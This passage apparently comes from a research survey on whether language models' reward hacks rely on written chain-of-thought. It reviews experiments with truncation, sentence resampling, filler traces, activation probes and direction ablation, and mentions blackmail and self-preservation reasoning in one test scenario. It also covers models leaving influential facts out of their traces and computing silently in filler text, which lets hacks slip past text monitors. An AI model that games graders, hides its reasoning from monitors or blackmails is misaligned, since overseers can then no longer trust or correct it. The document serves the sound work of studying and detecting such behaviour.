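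The math experiments by Wang and colleagues come fairly close to this ideal. With the answer leaked in the prompt, the model that had learned to hack could earn full reward at the beginning of its trace, while the model trained without the leak could earn it only once its reasoning had reached the answer. The experiments also used older Qwen and Llama models without a developer-trained switch between thinking and non-thinking, so a change of mode is less of a concern. But the answers could be longer than one token, and truncation can't rule out that later reasoning influenced some of them.

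Results from experiments with a leaked answer letter don't extend to every hack, because such a letter is close to the easiest thing a network could exploit in one forward pass. An unchanged average hack rate is much weaker evidence that the hack is computed in the forward pass when the model writes long programs and has learned separate habits for working with and without chain of thought.

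## Further tests that can tell the explanations apart

Turning reasoning off removes the whole trace, so it can't show which part of the trace mattered or how the loophole affected the answer. Other experiments change only a small part of the run, such as one fact in the prompt, a few sentences of reasoning or a direction in the network's activations. Researchers developed most of them on medical questions, exams and blackmail scenarios, so the experiments need some adapting to study reward hacks.

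### Influences that the trace leaves out

Bürger and colleagues looked for cases in which a model needed its chain of thought but still didn't mention something that influenced its answer. They needed tasks that a model could neither solve immediately nor guess. In one, the model had to choose among 10 thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. In another, it chose among 48 illnesses using the patient's age, sex and answers to an interview. In a third, it had to choose an athlete's sport from 14 options using eight facts, such as height and host city.

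For each fact, the researchers deleted the sentence that stated it and measured how much less often the model gave the right answer. This drop is the total effect, p_11 − p_01, with a fact about the patient in place of the loophole. They kept only cases where the total effect was above 8 percentage points and the reasoning met their 1% criterion for necessity.

They selected the cases using one batch of 1,000 traces per condition and measured their effects on a second. With a single batch, the effects would have looked too large in cases that passed the 8-point filter by luck, and the traces would have seemed to leave out more than they did.

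Dividing the total effect by p_11 gives R, the smallest share of right answers that the fact must have influenced. A second model then read the traces and estimated π, the share in which the fact played a part in the reasoning. Merely restating the fact didn't count, because models often begin by repeating the patient's details. The monitorability score compares the two shares:

```
monitorability score = min(1, π / R)
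```

For the invented `is_prime` rates of 40% with the faulty test and 2% without it, R is 0.95. If the reasoning used the faulty test in 57% of the hacking traces, the score would be 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6. The test's influence would then appear in the traces at most 60% as often as it occurred.

On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning. Whether the patient had a query about the thyroid hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. These facts almost never played a role in the written reasoning, so both scores were close to zero. On the task with 48 illnesses, the scores for age and sex were also well below 1.

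The model almost never reached these diagnoses without reasoning, so rationalization can't explain the omissions. They may be innocent, since normal laboratory values can differ between men and women and the model may have applied the right range without saying so. But a loophole could also influence the reasoning without being mentioned. A leaked answer might sway a series of close decisions in a long and apparently honest solution, and a monitor would find no sentence that planned a hack.

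The score penalizes only omissions, so a model that called every fact influential would get a perfect score. Measuring it also takes a lot of compute, about 5,000 GPU hours for experiments in which the largest model had 31 billion parameters.

### Adding the loophole after the reasoning

A low monitorability score doesn't show where the unmentioned fact came in. It might have shaped the reasoning throughout, or the model might have ignored it until the end and then adjusted the answer. Bürger and colleagues distinguished these with a test of the fact's direct effect:

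1. Generate a trace from a prompt that lacks the fact.
2. Force an answer at 20 evenly spaced points, and find the first point after which the model's preferred answer stops changing.
3. Put the fact into the prompt, but keep the trace up to that point as it was.
4. Force an answer again, and measure how much more likely the right answer has become.

As a transformer processes each token, it stores internal results that it can use when processing later tokens. If the network processed the old trace again after the new prompt, the added fact could change those results even though the words of the trace stayed the same. The researchers therefore reused the stored results from the first run, which left the model a single forward pass in which to use the fact.

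Where the trace is cut also matters. An early cut leaves the model with too little reasoning to reach the right answer under either prompt. By the end of the trace, the model has usually stated its answer, so the new fact is unlikely to change it.

The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning, which puts these cases at necessity Level 2 or above. When the researchers kept only the words and let the network process them again, the figures rose to 8% and 22%. For the thyroxine query, at least, some of the fact's influence could come through the network's internal processing of unchanged text. Experiments that control only the words of a trace, such as truncation, would miss this.

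These figures come from 13 and 14 patients with the same diagnosis. The test is also strict, because a model that needs three forward passes to use a fact would appear to depend on its reasoning almost as much as one that needs three hundred.

The test is easy to adapt to a leaked answer in a multiple-choice question. The experimenter generates traces without the leak, freezes them, adds the leak to the prompt and measures the probability of the leaked letter. If the letter becomes about as likely as when the leak is present from the start, the model can add the hack in one step at the end. If the probability barely changes even though the leak's total effect is large, the leak must affect the answer mainly through the reasoning.

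Programs are harder because there is no single token to read. For `is_prime`, the experimenter could generate traces with the fifth test corrected, put the faulty test back, and force the program to begin with a list of small primes:

```
def is_prime(n):
    if n in (2, 3, 5,
```

A program without the hack would almost certainly continue with 7, while a program that returns False for 7 has to skip it. If the faulty test lowered the probability of 7 by 30 percentage points when present throughout and by 27 when it appeared only at the end, the model could carry out nearly all of the hack without having reasoned about the test. But the forced opening could itself discourage hacking, so the experimenter should also check how often the model hacks when it writes its own opening.

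Bürger and colleagues studied only benign tasks and mentioned reward hacking as a hypothetical example. A model can legitimately use a patient's sex as evidence about a diagnosis, but it may recognize that it isn't supposed to use a loophole. That could make it more likely to discuss the loophole in its trace, or less likely to admit to using it. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the same test would turn out for reward hacks.

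### Removing sentences about the loophole

An experimenter can also edit the trace instead of the prompt. For `is_prime`, they could take a trace that led to the special case, remove the sentence about the fifth test, and let the model continue from there 100 times. If the hack rate falls, the sentence probably contributed to the hack.

Macar and colleagues did this in their blackmail scenario, using 20 traces from each of four models and 100 continuations per sentence. When they replaced each sentence only once, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. Plans had more influence than statements about self-preservation, but this became clear only when they looked at continuations in which the removed idea never came back. Getting such a continuation took one to four attempts for statements about self-preservation.

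The idea of special-casing 7 would probably be hard to remove, because the faulty test is still in the prompt and can lead the model back to it. Selecting only the runs in which the idea doesn't return may favor runs that would have produced honest code anyway, so a low hack rate among them doesn't prove that the missing sentence made the difference. Reporting the hack rate across all continuations as well would give a more cautious estimate.

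The result also depends on which sentence the experimenter removes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of resampling and used it to distinguish sentences that start a line of computation from sentences that carry out steps already determined. For example, "I will return False for 7" may start the hack, while a draft of the `if` statement may only carry it out. Removing the draft would then change little, even though the hack depends on written reasoning.

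### Inserting and replacing text

Replacing a sentence in the trace with a handwritten one can make the trace look less influential than it is. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of sentences sampled from the model at that point. Some of the sampled sentences eliminated blackmail completely.

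The model might be ignoring handwritten text because it notices that someone has edited its reasoning. Such explicit suspicion is probably uncommon, since Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models were only slightly able to detect such changes, and about as good at it with other models' traces as with their own. But a model can respond differently to unusual text without being able to report that anyone edited it, so sampled replacements are still better than handwritten ones.

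The research group EleutherAI has tried inserting reasoning that leads to reward hacks. It fine-tuned a copy of a model on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning, had the copy write reasoning traces, and used these as openings for the original model. These openings led to more exploits than openings written by unrelated models or by models prompted to write them. The original model was also more likely to produce the copy's openings itself than the other openings.

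This is good evidence that some written reasoning can cause an exploit, but it doesn't show that exploits need written reasoning. EleutherAI also used the openings to estimate how often the original model would hack without them, and early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. The model may have arrived at many of its exploits in ways that the inserted reasoning didn't cover.

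A more drastic edit replaces the whole trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took 50 correct responses for each model and dataset. In one test they replaced the reasoning with "...", and in another they added a mistake that implied the opposite answer. They concluded that models often reason post hoc on these tasks. An ellipsis is much shorter than a trace, so if the answer changes, the model may have needed either the words or the extra forward passes.

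Replacing the original trace with filler of the same length can help show whether a hack depends on what the trace says or only on its length. Wenlong Wang (2026) used this control on arithmetic problems in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* Models did better with a wordier trace than with a short one even when placeholders replaced every number in the reasoning, but unrelated filler of the same length gave none of that benefit. Wang also compared shorter and longer traces that the same model had written for the same question, following the same plan. Across 25 models, the extra length usually made little difference to accuracy, and where it did help, the gain was associated with text that checked the work.

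A reward hacking experiment could compare four versions of each trace:

- the original;
- a version in which neutral text of equal length replaces the sentences about the loophole;
- filler as long as the whole trace;
- an empty trace.

If the hack rate is high only with the original trace, the sentences about the loophole probably matter. If the rate is higher with filler than with an empty trace, the extra forward passes probably help the model hack.

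An important weakness of the filler control is that the network can use filler for hidden computation, as Brauer and colleagues found, so it could in principle work out a hack there. An experimenter should try several fillers, because Baherwani and colleagues found that different fillers help different models. If a hack disappears with all of them, it probably depends on the words. If it survives, the model may have computed it silently across the filler or may never have needed the extra tokens.

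### Detecting a hack in the activations

Activations can show that a hack is coming before the text does. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, and fine-tuned control versions on ordinary instructions. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few active features at a time, and trained classifiers on these features to tell the two versions apart. They averaged the classifiers' hacking probabilities for each token over the whole chain of thought.

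They also tested the classifiers on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data. When the models answered directly, the classifiers' F1 scores against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for models that had seen any hacking examples. This is a respectable result, since the classifiers had been trained only on the two extremes.

The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. In Falcon, it came late when the training data contained few hacking examples and was spread more evenly when the data contained many. The paper emphasizes that signals often appear early, but Qwen is a clear exception.

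An early signal also doesn't necessarily mean that a hack is already determined. The classifiers learned to recognize which version of the model produced the activations, not whether a particular response contained a hack. Fine-tuning may change a model's activations even in responses without a hack, and a classifier could detect that change in the first sentence.

For some of the models trained on 5% or 10% hacking data, the signal was stronger when they wrote a chain of thought than when they answered directly. Wilhelm and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and it can't show that the reasoning caused more hacking.

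### When the answer becomes readable

Goodfire measured when a model settles on an answer by training probes (small classifiers that read a network's activations) to predict the final answer from the opening part of a trace. They also had a language model classify whether the same text indicated an answer yet, and compared the results with the probes' predictions. Probes that used a single token did little better than chance, so the successful ones combined information from many tokens.

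On the MMLU exam, the probes could usually predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe and the text monitor improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a noticeable gap remained for GPT-OSS. So even on hard questions, a probe may be able to predict the answer before the text reveals it.

Written second thoughts often seemed to reflect real uncertainty. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking were about half as common per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Reconsiderations in these traces tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while in GPT-OSS the written turning points tended to come before the shift. A change of mind in the text may therefore reflect an internal change in one model and help cause it in another.

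Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning contributes to the answer before the model commits to one, while later steps seem to have no causal influence. After that point, the model's guesses almost always matched its final answer. This is good evidence that the answer had become stable, but a mistake inserted later might still have changed it, since Zhao and colleagues found influential steps even near the end of traces.

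A similar experiment on `is_prime` would train a probe to predict whether a run will end in a special case, and record the first sentence that reveals the plan. Both hacking and honest runs should contain the faulty test, or the probe could succeed just by recognizing it. If the probe can separate future hacks from future honest programs before the model has written anything, something in the network already favors one outcome. But if every run has the same prompt, the activations at the end of the prompt are also the same, and the probe can only learn the average hack rate. The experimenter therefore needs many tasks with faulty tests, including some where the model usually hacks and some where it usually doesn't.

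### From a readable signal to a cause

To show that a signal in the activations causes a hack, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behavior changes. Being able to read the hack from the activations isn't enough, because the network may represent a way to cheat without using it. The signal and the hack may also have a common cause, such as a hard problem that makes the model less confident and more likely to cheat.

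Beigi and colleagues found directions in the model's activations for judging correctness, predicting the grader and explaining exploits. They computed each direction by comparing the model's average activations before strong and weak assessments of the same kind. Removing all three directions from the activations reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, or directions computed from shuffled labels, had less effect.

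Without a grader, removing the three directions lowered the model's coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 0.44. But removing the three directions also led to fewer partly correct solutions that passed the flawed grader and more ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore interpret the directions as contributing to grader-dependent behavior in general, not just hacking.

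Their model also knew much more about exploits than it wrote down. When they asked it directly how a given solution exploited the grader, about a third of the understanding it showed was missing from its chains of thought. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because a model can know about an exploit without using it.

Running the same removal with reasoning on and off would test more directly whether the hack depends on written reasoning. If the removal reduces hacking even when the model must answer in a single token, the hack uses the removed information without any written reasoning. If it reduces hacking only when the model reasons in writing, the information may help the model write the plan.

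### Testing the tests

Early answering and adding mistakes both began as ways to measure whether a trace is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Such measures are hard to check because researchers rarely know how a model reached its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the existing measures as proxies and studies how far they agree as models are optimized. Agreement would be some evidence that the measures are right, though two measures can also agree because they make the same mistake.

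*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) compares faithfulness measures with a known ground truth. Bürger and colleagues cite it among studies that use benign tasks as stand-ins for misbehavior, so it doesn't show how well the same measures would work on reward hacks. It is still a good reason not to base a conclusion on one measure.

Researchers could check a test on models that they have deliberately trained to hack, so that they know whether each hack needs written reasoning. They could train one model to copy a leaked answer letter with its thinking block empty, so that it learns a one-step rule. They could train another on a leak that requires looking up values through a long chain of tables, and confirm that it can't follow the chain without writing. A useful test should tell the two models apart. It could still fail on hacks that a model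 picked up by accident, which may mix several mechanisms.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations to compare are written planning, hidden planning, a learned reflex, and post-hoc rationalization. In written planning, the model works out the hack in its trace and relies on that text. Post-hoc rationalization mainly explains the trace. The choice that the trace justifies must come from hidden planning or a reflex, so the predictions of rationalization overlap with theirs.

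The table is based on the assumptions that one explanation holds for every hack and that the model has no room to write out reasoning in its answer. If a model that plans in writing also has another way to reach the hack when the plan is missing, turning reasoning off or removing the plan may not change the hack rate.

| Test | Written planning | Hidden planning | Learned reflex | Post-hoc rationalization |
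|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn reasoning off | Hack rate falls to about the accident rate | Little change if the planning fits into the remaining passes | Little change | Little change |
| Measure the monitorability score for the loophole | Close to 1 | Can be low | Can be low | Can be low, with other reasons in the trace |
| Add the loophole after fixing the trace | Small share of the total effect | Large if one pass is enough, otherwise small | Most of the total effect | Large if the choice takes one pass |
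| Remove the sentences about the loophole and keep the idea out | Hack rate falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the trace with filler of equal length | Hack rate falls to about the accident rate | Hack survives, perhaps more often than with an empty trace | About the same as with an empty trace | About the same as with the original trace |
| Predict the hack from activations | Reliable only once the plan is in the text | Possible before the text reveals the plan | Possible once the trigger appears | Possible before the trace gives its reasons |
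| Suppress the internal representation of the hack | Model may recover the plan from the text | Both the hack and the text preparing for it change | Hack may stop, but the text before it stays the same | Hack stops, and the trace no longer argues for it |
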